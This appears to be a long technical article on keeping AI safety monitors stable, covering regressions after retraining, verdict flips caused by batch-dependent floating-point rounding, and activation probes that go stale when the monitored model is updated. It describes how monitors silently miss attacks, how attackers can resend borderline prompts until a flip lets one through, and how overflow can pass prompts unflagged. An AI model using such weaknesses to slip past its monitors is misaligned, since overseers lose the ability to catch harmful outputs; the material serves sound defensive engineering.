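Some churn is harmless. A guard model might label a phishing request "fraud" in one release and "malware" in the next, and block it both times. In *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023) describe a switch from one wrong answer to another as benign, and focus on "negative flips", inputs that the old version judged correctly and the new one gets wrong. Engineers also call these regressions.

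When the only verdicts are "allow" and "flag" and there is a right answer, every change is either a fix or a regression. Churn is then fixes plus regressions, and the gain in accuracy is fixes minus regressions, so

regressions = (churn − gain) / 2.

In one of Prastalo and Jablonka's data sets, on whether molecules block a certain enzyme, two retrained models classified 16.1% of molecules differently and differed in accuracy by 1.8 points. Switching from the less accurate model to the more accurate one would still have changed the classification of about 7% of all the molecules from right to wrong.

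A related measure, backward compatibility, is the share of the old version's correct verdicts that the new version keeps. In the example with 90% and 91% accuracy, it could be between 90% and 100%. *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (Suzuki, 2026) cites a user study in which careless updates made people less productive when making decisions with a model's help. People learn when they can trust a model, and what they have learned becomes wrong when an update causes a regression.

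For a safety monitor, it also matters which way the verdict changed. Users complain when the service newly refuses a harmless request, but attackers don't report a newly missed attack. An attacker can save blocked prompts and resend them after each release. Suppose the old and new versions each miss 10% of known attacks but have no misses in common. The measured miss rate stays at 10%, but 20% of the attacks have worked against one version or the other.

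Overall churn is a poor way to find newly missed attacks. In the invented service with 10 million harmless prompts and 1,000 attacks a day, a new version might miss 200 attacks that the old one caught. This would be a serious failure for the monitor, but it would add only 0.002 percentage points to churn. Each newly flagged harmless prompt matters less than a missed attack, but there are far more of them. If the new version flagged another 0.1% of harmless prompts, that would be 10,000 more a day. Operators need to count newly missed attacks and newly flagged harmless prompts separately.

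### Reducing churn

One way to make a new version behave like the old one is to train it partly on the old one's answers. This is a form of distillation, a technique in which one model learns from another's outputs. In *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021) proceed roughly as follows:

1. Run the old model on every training example and record the probability it gives.
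2. Mix that probability with the true label: target = λ × label + (1 − λ) × old probability.
3. Train the new model to match these targets.
4. Repeat with values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9, and keep the model with the least churn among those at least as accurate as ordinary retraining.

For an attack prompt (label 1) that the old monitor scored 0.3, with λ set to 0.6, the target is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72. The new model still learns that the prompt is an attack, but less strongly than it would from the label alone. Jiang and colleagues show mathematically that training on such targets gives approximately the same result as minimizing errors under a fixed limit on churn.

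Churn fell from 4.43% with ordinary retraining to 2.91% on a phishing data set, and from 18.16% to 8.99% on an electricity data set. Step 4 rules out any loss of average accuracy. Reducing churn further can lower accuracy.

By the formula for regressions, a method that lowers churn without changing accuracy must remove as many fixes as regressions, and some of the lost fixes could be the reason for retraining. If the old monitor gave riddle attacks a probability of 0.1 and λ is 0.5, their training target is only 0.55. An earlier method from Cormier and colleagues copies the old model only where it was right. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, this usually left more churn than distillation at the same accuracy, and on the electricity data it did not reduce churn at all (18.22%). They argue that the method leaves out how unsure the old model was about its mistakes. An operator who uses distillation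 could still reasonably set λ to 1 for the attacks that prompted the retraining, so that the new version learns those from the labels alone.

Adam and colleagues instead keep the old model in service and combine its output with the new one's. In one version of the method, the system uses the new model's answer only if the new model is more confident than the old one, both at the end of training and on average over training. Otherwise it uses the old model's answer. This rule can't add regressions to those the new model already has, because it only ever replaces a new answer with an old one. On film reviews, regressions fell from 6.4% to 2.2% (compared with 5.0% for distillation), and accuracy was as high as with ordinary retraining. However, the service has to run two models on every request, and the system will still let through a new kind of attack if the old model is confident that it's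 harmless.

An operator who worries mainly about newly missed attacks could flag a prompt whenever either the old or the new version does. The combination would never miss an attack that the old version caught. But it would keep all the old version's wrong flags and add the new version's, so its false-positive rate could be as high as the sum of the two versions' rates.

Other methods make the training process less random. In co-distillation, engineers train two models side by side, penalize differences between their predictions, and release one. In bagging, they train several models on random resamples of the data and average their outputs. Prastalo and Jablonka's twin-bootstrap method combines the two.

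| Method | Tested on | Effect | Accuracy | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation from the old model (Jiang and colleagues) | phishing data | churn from 4.4% to 2.9% | no loss | a training run for each λ |
| Choosing between old and new (Adam and colleagues) | film reviews | regressions from 6.4% to 2.2% | no loss | two models per request |
| Co-distillation (Bhojanapalli and colleagues) | ImageNet | churn from 15.2% to 11.5% | up 0.7 points | twice the training |
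| Bagging with five models (Prastalo and Jablonka) | nine chemistry data sets | churn down 40–54% | no loss | five times the training |
| Twin-bootstrap (Prastalo and Jablonka) | the same | churn down 65% (median) | down 0.7 points on average | twice the training |

The rows use different measures and different data, so they don't show which method is best. Settings also don't always carry over from one kind of model to another. When Prastalo and Jablonka used the twin-bootstrap setting from their small networks on larger pretrained ones, accuracy fell by 11 to 26 points, and they had to choose a much weaker setting. Anyone who fine-tunes a guard model from a pretrained language model will probably have to repeat that search. Prastalo and Jablonka also note that "low churn is not correctness", since a model can make the same mistakes every time it is retrained.

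### Keeping the meaning of a threshold

A retrained monitor may rank prompts better than the old one but put its scores on a different scale. A rule that blocks everything above 0.8 could then block twice as much. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, describes a method from the networking company Cisco that prevents this by converting the scores at every release. Engineers score a large set of harmless inputs with the new version and sort the results to find the false-positive rate that a threshold at any raw score would give. A fixed table converts each rate into a calibrated score, which is the only score the customer sees. In every release, the monitor should flag one harmless input in 1,000 at a threshold of 0.50.

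Berlin tested the conversion on a detector of credit card fraud, using 139,315 harmless transactions that had played no part in the fitting:

| Calibrated threshold | Raw score in this detector | Intended false-positive rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0008 | 10% | 10.053% |
| 0.30 | 0.0036 | 1% | 1.023% |
| 0.50 | 0.0207 | 0.1% | 0.1005% |
| 0.70 | 0.9993 | 0.01% | 0.0093% |

The measured rates are close to the intended ones, although the last is based on just 13 transactions. Low rates need a lot of data. With n harmless inputs and a target rate p, random error is about 2√(p/n) in either direction. To keep this error within a fraction r of the target, an operator needs roughly n = 4/(r²p) harmless inputs. Staying within a quarter of a 0.1% target takes 64,000 inputs, and staying within a tenth of a 0.01% target takes 4 million.

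The harmless inputs used to set a threshold also have to resemble live traffic. Basciano and colleagues set a malware detector's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on one set of harmless files, but measured 1.45% on another set from different software. Shire and Kim cite Berlin's method and reset a single threshold in a similar way after a backbone update.

Calibrating a retrained classifier preserves its false-positive rate but not necessarily its true-positive rate. Berlin notes that a detector that had stopped catching attacks would still calibrate perfectly well, so engineers have to compare true-positive rates separately. Individual verdicts can also change, since two releases that each flag exactly one in 1,000 harmless prompts might flag entirely different ones.

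### A demand that retraining can meet

If a customer requires the same verdict for every input, a new version would have to miss every attack the old one missed and repeat all its wrong flags. It might be cheaper or faster to run, but retraining to improve the verdicts would be pointless. Raising accuracy by one percentage point requires changing at least 1% of verdicts, even if every change corrects an error.

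It is more workable to require identical verdicts on a protected set and allow changes within stated limits elsewhere. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) proposed an early version of the protected set for malware detectors. Each customer keeps a list of past false alarms and switches to the vendor's new model only if that model classifies all of them correctly. Otherwise, the customer keeps a locally corrected copy of the old model. This protects customers from seeing the same false alarm twice. But a list of false alarms can't reveal newly missed malware, so a safety monitor's protected set should also include confirmed attacks.

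Somebody should check every verdict in the set, or the operator will be preserving mistakes. Prompts that flip between trial retrainings are good candidates for checking. In Prastalo and Jablonka's tests, one extra retraining was enough to identify 30% of the inputs, which contained 48% to 83% of all flips. If the company's policy changes, someone has to correct the set before engineers test the next version against it.

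Engineers can also give protected inputs extra weight during training. Suzuki's method for decision trees, for example, penalizes changes on a chosen set of inputs, by default those that the old model got right. It is designed to preserve the tree's explanations, but the same approach could preserve verdicts. The new version may memorize the protected prompts and misclassify close variants, so engineers should reserve some variants for testing.

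Passing a test on a hand-picked set is also weak evidence about other traffic. If 3,000 randomly chosen prompts all keep their verdicts, an operator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of similar prompts have changed. The same result on 3,000 famous attacks doesn't support that conclusion, so the demand needs its second part. For the invented service, an operator might allow a new version to change verdicts on at most 0.03% of live traffic, newly flag at most 0.01% of harmless prompts, and newly miss at most 1% of a large labelled collection of attacks. The first limit allows about 3,000 changed verdicts a day, few enough for people to read a good sample.

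## Why the same weights can give different verdicts

The same weights on the same chip can give one prompt slightly different scores, depending on how many other requests the server is handling at that moment. If the threshold lies between two of those scores, the verdict changes too. The old version's verdicts can therefore vary without any update, which limits on how many verdicts a new version may change don't take into account.

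### How other people's traffic affects a score

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. This rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits might run a toy monitor that flags any prompt scoring 5.00 or more, where the score is the sum of 4.99, 0.004, 0.004 and 0.004.

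- If the computer adds from left to right, the first step gives 4.994, which it rounds to 4.99. The other two steps go the same way. The final score is 4.99, and the monitor allows the prompt.
- If the computer adds the two halves separately, it gets 4.99 from the first pair and 0.008 from the second. Together they make 4.998, which it rounds to 5.00, and the monitor flags the prompt.

The exact answer is 5.002. The number formats computers use usually keep more digits than this, but a language model does billions of additions for every token.

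The order changes because a GPU divides its work among many cores, and the fastest division depends on the size of the batch. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a two-core chip. With one request, the software splits the request's numbers between the cores to keep both busy, then adds the two cores' sums. With four requests, each core can take whole requests and add each one's numbers from left to right. In real software, the split varies in a similar way for matrix multiplication, attention and normalization, the three parts of a language model that add up long lists of numbers.

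Servers build batches from whatever requests have arrived, so batch size varies with load. The number of other requests in a batch can change the last digits of a request's result, though their content has no effect. A routine is batch-invariant if a request's result doesn't depend on what else is in the batch, and most fast routines aren't. This variation is normal software behavior, unlike the compiler fault that Anthropic found in 2025.

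An individual user sees results vary because the other requests sent to the server are never the same twice. The server as a whole is deterministic, so an identical set of requests would give identical results. Engineers often blame the variation on parallel cores finishing in an unpredictable order, but *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the American AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, argues that this is mostly wrong for language models. A GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gives exactly the same answer each time.

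To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to 0, so the model always took the most probable token. The answers should have been identical, but there were 80 different ones, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and more differences followed. With batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 answers were the same.

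### How often probe verdicts flip

One different token can completely change the rest of a chatbot's answer, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. A probe that scores a prompt doesn't feed its output back in this way, so its verdicts ought to be steadier. Khatri (2026) tested this in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes had two easy tasks, telling positive film reviews from negative ones and spam text messages from ordinary ones.

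Khatri ran the models at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and in three number formats: fp32, fp16 and bf16. fp32 uses 32 bits for each number and keeps about seven significant digits. fp16 and bf16 use 16 bits and are faster. bf16 can store much larger numbers than fp16 but keeps only two or three significant digits. Khatri trained each of 768 probes on activations from one set-up and tested it on the others. Khatri counted a flip when the same probe gave different verdicts on activations from two runs on the same example. Some probes read the last token of the prompt, and others read the 5th, 10th or 20th token of the model's reply.

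| What differed between the two runs | Prompt | 5th token | 10th token | 20th token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in fp32 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Batch size, in fp16 | 0.018% | 0.160% | 0.267% | 0.630% |
| Batch size, in bf16 | 0.143% | 1.121% | 2.183% | 3.628% |
| Number format (fp32 or bf16) | 0.117% | 1.382% | 2.686% | 4.371% |

In bf16, changing the batch size flipped about one verdict in 700 at the prompt and one in 28 at the 20th token. By the 20th token, the two runs had generated different tokens for about a quarter of the examples. Where the text had diverged, 13.19% of verdicts flipped, compared with 0.283% where it matched at every position Khatri checked. More than nine-tenths of the flips at the 20th token therefore came from differences in the text given to the probes.

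The probes' verdicts changed much less often than the models' outputs. At the prompt, the bf16 change that flipped 0.143% of probe verdicts changed the model's choice of next token 2.1% of the time. A probe picks between two options that are usually far apart, whereas a language model picks from 100,000 or more tokens, and the top two are often nearly tied.

In fp32, changing the batch size flipped none of 201,960 verdicts. The activations were not always bitwise identical, but the differences were too small to change a verdict. Khatri cautions that this result applies to particular chips and routines and may not hold for fp32 in general.

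An ordinary accuracy test would have missed most of the flips. Across all the comparisons, 2.76% of verdicts at the 20th token changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points. Most of the flips cancelled out, with 6,671 in one direction and 6,813 in the other. As with retraining, an operator has to compare verdicts one by one to find them.

One combination, Google's Gemma 3 4B in fp16, failed outright. Fp16 can't store numbers above 65,504, so the model's activations overflowed and became "not a number", a special value for undefined results. Khatri left these runs out of the analysis, but the same failure could be dangerous in a live service. In standard floating-point arithmetic, "not a number" is never greater than or equal to anything, so a monitor that flags scores at or above a threshold would allow every affected prompt unless its code checked for this value.

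These rates are hard to predict for a real safety monitor. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, since they work on harder inputs with strict thresholds, and production batches are often larger than 16. But two runs that each flag very little traffic can't differ on much of it, as with two versions of a monitor. Flips would be rare in traffic as a whole but concentrated in prompts near the threshold, such as the student's question about the Equifax breach.

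### Refusals under batching

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines a related decision, whether a chat model refuses a harmful request. The chat model makes this decision itself, without a separate monitor, but a guard model that writes its label as text works in much the same way.

Kadadekar gave three small models the same prompts at batch sizes from 1 to 32, always at temperature 0. Some prompts tested safety, and others asked ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions as a control. An automatic scorer found that 0.51% of the safety labels changed with batch size, compared with 0.14% of the control labels. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed answers and judged that only 17 were real changes of behaviour. In most of the rest, the model had refused both times in different words, and the scorer had labelled the two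 refusals differently. The corrected safety rate was about 0.16%, close to the control rate, though it relies on one person's judgement of the answers.

A larger test with 15 models found no general tendency for safety answers to change more than others. The rate of safety flips ranged from 0% to 2.39%, and a company's alignment method did not predict it. The best predictor was how often a model's output changed at all with batch size (a correlation of 0.909), partly because a refusal can't flip unless the text changes. Models switched from answering to refusing 159 times and from refusing to answering 81 times.

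Kadadekar also tested whether it matters which other requests share the batch, and found no overall effect. But the test could not have detected a difference smaller than 4.7 percentage points, and Kadadekar could confirm in only 22.1% of cases that the requests had run together. Of the 31 flips, 28 were towards answering a harmful request. That is too few flips to act on, but an operator with a lot of traffic might want to repeat the test.

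Kadadekar reran 55 of the prompts whose scores had changed earlier. With ordinary routines, 22 of them flipped again. With batch-invariant routines on the same hardware, none flipped, and every answer stayed the same word for word. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals with the batch settings and routines that the live service uses, rather than giving up batching.

### Ways to get the same result every time

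The most direct remedy is to replace the fast routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size. Thinking Machines released a set of these, and vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving language models, now offer modes based on the same idea.

These modes work better for some models than others. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the scores that models gave to every possible next token, bit for bit. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed all 784 comparisons. With Gemma 3 4B, it passed only 193 of 296 comparisons between batches and none of the 90 where the server had split a long prompt differently. One cause was an attention routine that chose its method based on the longest text in the batch. A mismatch in the last bit need not change any verdict, but an operator who needs exact results has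 to test the mode on the model in use. Qin and colleagues also built their own server, with a computer-checked proof that such choices can't affect the result, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models.

One of their tests compared processing text one token at a time with processing it all at once. A model writes a reply the first way, but an engineer who replays a stored conversation to investigate an old verdict usually uses the second. With Llama and vLLM's ordinary mode, only 53 of 384 results were the same both ways. A replay can therefore give a slightly different score from the original, even if the engineer has the exact release bundle.

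A second approach is to let the fast routines run and then check their work. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, describe a system that does this in four steps:

1. The server writes a few dozen tokens in the ordinary way, in whatever batch is convenient.
2. It recomputes those tokens together in a batch of fixed size, so the additions always happen in the same order.
3. It releases the tokens that match, along with the first corrected one.
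4. It discards everything after that and continues from there.

In one test, more than half of the requests needed no correction. Requests that don't need exact results skip the check and lose almost no speed.

*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reduces the amount of checking. Rounding can change the chosen token only if the top two candidates are nearly tied, and in the paper's tests, changing the batch size altered 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens. The system therefore checks a token only if the gap between the top two is below a set cutoff. For Llama 3.1 8B, it checked 18.56% of tokens and added 29.0% to the running time, compared with 64.6% for LLM-42 on the same machine. On a reasoning model that often had near-ties, it was slower than LLM-42, adding 84.5% compared with 72.0%. Chu and colleagues chose the cutoff for each model by trial, so the method has no guarantee beyond the texts they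 tested.

CoRun, built by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the fast routines and fixes the batch size instead. Most routines treat every request in a batch of a given size alike, so fixing the size keeps a request's result the same. CoRun processes each new prompt by itself, then generates all the replies in batches of exactly 256, filling empty places with dummy requests. It handled 15% to 324% more output than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but the dummy requests waste computation when the server has few requests. With a single active request, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode when it padded the batch beyond 64. Zhao and colleagues recommend it for large offline jobs.

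### Why the reported costs differ

The smallest reported slowdown from making outputs reproducible is 1.8%, measured by a company that sells reproducibility. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's service, which lets customers challenge any output. A committee then reruns the request and compares the results byte by byte, and the operator loses a deposit if they differ. At the high end, Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode could cut throughput, the amount of output per second, by 74%.

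| Method | Set-up | Cost compared with ordinary serving |
|---|---|---|
| EigenAI's own routines (Alves and colleagues) | batches of about 8, one type of chip | 1.8% more time |
| SGLang's deterministic mode (Gond and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 24–36% less throughput |
| Batch-invariant routines (Thinking Machines) | Qwen3 8B, 1,000 short replies | 62% more time |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode (Zhao and colleagues) | three large models | up to 74% less throughput |
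| LLM-42 (Gond and colleagues) | 1 request in 11 needs exact results | 2% less throughput |
| LLM-42 (Chu and colleagues) | every request needs exact results | 48–72% more time |
| MarginGate (Chu and colleagues) | the same | 9–85% more time |
| CoRun (Zhao and colleagues) | one writing step for 32 requests | 68% more time |

Some of the spread comes only from the units used. An operator who loses 74% of throughput needs almost four times as many machines for the same traffic, while one who loses 24% to 36% needs 1.3 to 1.6 times as many.

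The slowdown also depends on the baseline. EigenAI builds on llama.cpp, a program whose main routines already add numbers in a fixed order, so it had little speed to lose. Zhao and colleagues started from vLLM's standard mode, which adapts its routines closely to each batch. In their tests, some batch-invariant matrix multiplications took up to 36 times as long as the standard ones, and the time for one text-generation step rose from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds.

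EigenAI's guarantee is also more limited. It varied the batch size by only 20% in either direction, whereas a public service might go from one request to hundreds. It requires every machine to have the same type of GPU, because results from two generations of NVIDIA chips never matched exactly. The engineers also traced some differences to faulty memory, and now require error-correcting memory. A company that uses several kinds of chips, as Anthropic does, would have to divide its service into separate parts to adopt these rules.

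The share of requests that need exact results can matter more than the method. When Gond and colleagues added one such request to ten ordinary ones in SGLang, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and throughput fell by 56%. LLM-42 slowed only the request that needed checking.

An operator can make a guard model deterministic without touching the main model, but a probe's exact scores require exact activations from the main model, which could mean slowing it for every user. A probe that reads only the prompt adds less overhead, because the operator needs exact results only for the pass that reads the prompt, not for the reply. LLM-42 and CoRun both get these results by keeping other users' prompts out of that pass.

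### Exact results or a margin

Most monitors that turn a fixed text into a score don't need exact results for every request. They need the verdict to be the same, and an operator can arrange that with a margin around the threshold. This borrows MarginGate's idea and applies it to the monitor's score:

1. Score a large sample of prompts at many batch sizes, and also with deterministic routines. Find the largest difference, d, between an ordinary score and the deterministic one.
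2. In service, accept the ordinary score if it is more than d away from the threshold.
3. If it is closer than that, score the prompt again with the deterministic routines and use that result.

Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and d is 0.01. A prompt that scores 0.83 must have a deterministic score of at least 0.82, so the monitor can flag it at once. A prompt that scores 0.805 could have a deterministic score on either side of 0.80, so the monitor checks which side it falls on. As long as the two scores never differ by more than d, the final verdict always matches the deterministic one, and only the few prompts near the threshold need this check.

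The weak point is d, because the largest difference in a sample may not be the largest possible. For Llama 3.1 8B, Chu and colleagues measured rounding differences that suggested a margin of 1.81, but they needed 4.0 before every test output matched. An operator should probably start with at least twice the measured value and keep checking a sample of the accepted scores.

Some protection against flips is worth having even if few users would notice one, because attackers can retry. If a borderline attack gets past the monitor at one in ten of the batch sizes it meets, someone who sends it 20 times at different moments has an 88% chance of getting it through at least once. Checking the scores near the threshold removes that advantage. Flagging everything near the threshold without checking takes less compute but produces more wrong flags.

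A margin around the score can't help if the text itself changes. A guard model that writes out its reasoning before its label may reason differently after one different token and end with the opposite label. An operator who wants consistent labels from it needs deterministic generation, or a guard that gives its label first. A monitor that reads the main model's replies will also see different replies to the same prompt. A different verdict may then be correct, because one reply might contain something harmful that the other left out. It is more sensible to require the same verdict whenever the monitor reads the same stored reply. One of Khatri's suggestions for probes on generated text is to run the finished text through the model again deterministically before scoring it, which would meet this requirement.

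Exact results are necessary when someone has to prove what a monitor computed, as in EigenAI's disputes, or when engineers need to know whether a score changed because of a new release or because of server load. Both jobs can run on machines that don't handle live traffic. An operator who replays 10,000 stored prompts before each release can accept a fourfold slowdown that would be too expensive for 10 million requests a day.

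## When the monitored model is updated and the monitor is not

A margin around the threshold can absorb the small score changes that batching causes. Replacing the model that an activation probe reads can change every score by much more, even if the probe's weights and threshold stay the same.

### A component that somebody else replaces

A probe reuses its backbone's computations, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues describe in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. It therefore depends on a model that the probe's owner may not control. A company that builds on an open model gets a new version when the model's developer releases one. Inside a large company, one team may run the probes while another trains the main model. Unless the teams release the probe and backbone together, the backbone can change while the probe stays the same.

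The probe still runs if the new model has the same number of activations in each layer as the old one. Researchers call a probe stale if a change of model has made it unreliable, but they disagree about how to measure staleness.

### A shift that AUROC misses

Suppose a probe's scores for harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.326 then flags 1% of them. If an update to the monitored model adds 1 to every score, the same threshold flags every harmless prompt that previously scored at least 1.326, or about 9.2% of them.

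| Effect of the update | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Adds 1 to every score | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |
| Subtracts 1 from every score | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |

AUROC stays the same when every score shifts by the same amount. In a service with 10 million harmless prompts a day, adding 1 to every score would raise the number of wrong flags from 100,000 to about 920,000 a day. Subtracting 1 would halve the number of attacks caught, which is harder to notice than a rise in wrong flags.

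Updating the monitored model can shift the scores of an unchanged linear probe because each score is a weighted sum of the model's activations. If the average activations for harmless prompts move in the direction of the probe's weights, their average score rises. Movement at right angles to the weights has no effect on the score, so a model can change a great deal internally without changing how the probe ranks prompts.

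Tsatsos (2026) measured both effects in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, which have learned only to continue text. He then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model: a chat model and a "distilled" model trained on a stronger model's reasoning. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on one test set changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. If only the turn mattered, a 30-degree turn would cut the separation between safe and unsafe prompts to 87% (the cosine of 30 degrees) of what a probe could achieve on the new model. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of that achievable separation.

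Tsatsos concludes that operators can reuse such probes. But at their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. He advises anyone who deploys a probe to set its threshold using their own data.

### Sixteen public updates

Shire and Kim measured how a deployed threshold performs after a model update, using 16 pairs of public models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of an older version and its update. For each pair, they trained linear probes on the old model, set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then ran the new model with the probes' weights and threshold frozen. They also tested two of the pairs on a second dataset, for a total of 18 test cells. To reduce random variation, they averaged each result over five probes and 1,000 random splits of the harmless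 prompts.

The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 cells and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when Mistral 7B went from its base version to its "instruct" version, which is further trained to follow instructions. No cell's AUROC changed by more than 0.0058.

| Update | False-positive rate, as a multiple of the old rate | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
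|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo 2 7B, first to second fine-tuned version | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

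(The first multiple is larger than 15.12 divided by 1.01 because it averages the ratios from the individual splits.)

The last row is the most worrying for safety because the probe lost half its detections after what looked like a minor version change, even though AUROC fell by only 0.004. In the 10 cells where wrong flags at least doubled, the probe also caught more harmful prompts, so an operator who tested only on attacks would have thought the update had improved the monitor.

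An acceptable overall rate can also hide a problem with one kind of prompt. When Microsoft updated Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's overall false-positive rate rose by only 17%, but it flagged 2.2 times as many of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a collection that includes questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" The student's question about the Equifax breach is similar.

Changing the GPU had almost no effect by comparison. Shire and Kim ran one Mistral model on two generations of NVIDIA GPU. The activations matched exactly at only one of the 17 layers they checked, but at every layer the false-positive rate stayed within 0.3% of its original value.

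They also made their own updates by fine-tuning Mistral 7B on different data. At the worst-affected layer, 25 steps of training on a safety dataset raised the false-positive rate to 21 times its target, while the same amount of training on general instructions raised it to 1.6 times. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side that the probe treats as harmful, though they did only one training run on each dataset and don't claim to have shown the cause. If they are right, an update that makes the main model more cautious may be especially likely to raise its monitor's false-positive rate.

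### What the two phases can't settle

In the first phase of Shire and Kim's work, which mostly compared base models with instruct models, the false-positive rate at least doubled in 8 of 9 cells. In the second phase, which mostly compared instruct models with each other, it at least doubled in 2 of 9 cells and fell by more than half in one. These results may suggest, but do not establish, that updating from one instruct model to the next is safer.

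Shire and Kim warn against this because the phases also differ in other ways. In the first, they gave every model plain text and averaged the activations over the whole prompt. In the second, they gave instruct models their usual chat format and averaged over the user's message only. They had no written rule for choosing the pairs in the first phase, but fixed one in advance for the second. When they repeated the second phase with probes that read only the last position in the formatted prompt, no cell's rate doubled, and two more fell by at least half.

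There is some independent evidence that models change most in the step from base to instruct. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models (2026)* compared the directions that probes used at successive stages of training OLMo models. The directions in the fine-tuned versions were nearly identical, with a cosine of at least 0.998, where 1 means the same direction. Between the base and the fine-tuned versions, the cosine was only 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger. Shire and Kim's OLMo results fit this pattern, with a large jump after the first fine-tuning and almost no change later. But the Mistral update that halved detection was from one instruct model to another, so an operator can't skip the test just because both versions are instruct models.

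### Predicting the damage from two numbers

Most of the change in the false-positive rate comes from changes in the mean and the spread of the harmless scores. Shire and Kim showed this with what they call a two-moment model ("moments" here are the mean and the standard deviation). It takes each harmless prompt's old score and computes

new score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁ / σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the same quantities after it. Counting how many of the computed scores reach the threshold gives a false-positive rate to compare with the real one.

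In the earlier example, suppose the update raises the mean from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2. A harmless prompt that used to score 1.8 now scores 0.5 + 1.8 × 1.2 = 2.66, which is above the threshold of 2.326. About 6.4% of harmless prompts now score above the threshold. Accounting for the change in the mean but not the wider spread would give 3.4%.

Shire and Kim recorded their predictions for the second phase before they had any of its scores. Across 63 combinations of update and layer, the model came within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 90.5% of cases, compared with 73.0% for the shift in the mean alone. Many of those rates had hardly moved, so they were easy to match. Among the 22 that had moved, the model came that close in 77.3% of cases and the shift in the mean alone in 40.9%. The model can explain a change only after the fact, because it needs the new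 scores of the same prompts.

An operator can use the same idea as a check after each update. It needs no new labels, only the stored harmless prompts that set the threshold:

1. Score the stored prompts with the new backbone.
2. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of their scores before and after the update.
3. For each, work out what share of a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation would be above the threshold.
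4. Raise an alarm if the share has at least doubled or has fallen by half or more.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Shire and Kim compared this with an AUROC check based on criteria from Duan (2026). That check raises an alarm if AUROC has fallen by at least 0.05 or is now below 0.70. They tested both, and two other methods, on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first phase. They counted an update as damaging if the real false-positive rate, measured on other prompts, had at least doubled or halved.

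| Check | Damaging updates detected | Harmless updates passed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate, from mean and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC check missed almost all of the damaging updates, and the general test raised an alarm for nearly half of the updates that did no damage. Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well as the estimate. But counting is imprecise in small samples, and with 1,000 stored prompts only about 10 should be above the threshold.

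As with calibration, a check that uses only harmless prompts can't measure missed attacks, so an operator also has to rescore a stored set of labelled harmful prompts.

### When the ranking suffers too

AUROC held up less well in Duan's own tests. He trained probes for four tasks on two open models, froze the probes' weights, and applied up to 12 kinds of update to each model, for 2,520 tests in total. After fine-tuning, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of the tests, depending on the method. After quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory, it fell that far in only 1% to 3%. Fine-tuning left 13.75% of the probes with an AUROC below 0.70, and quantization left none. Duan's explanation is that quantization methods are meant to preserve what the model computes, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change it.

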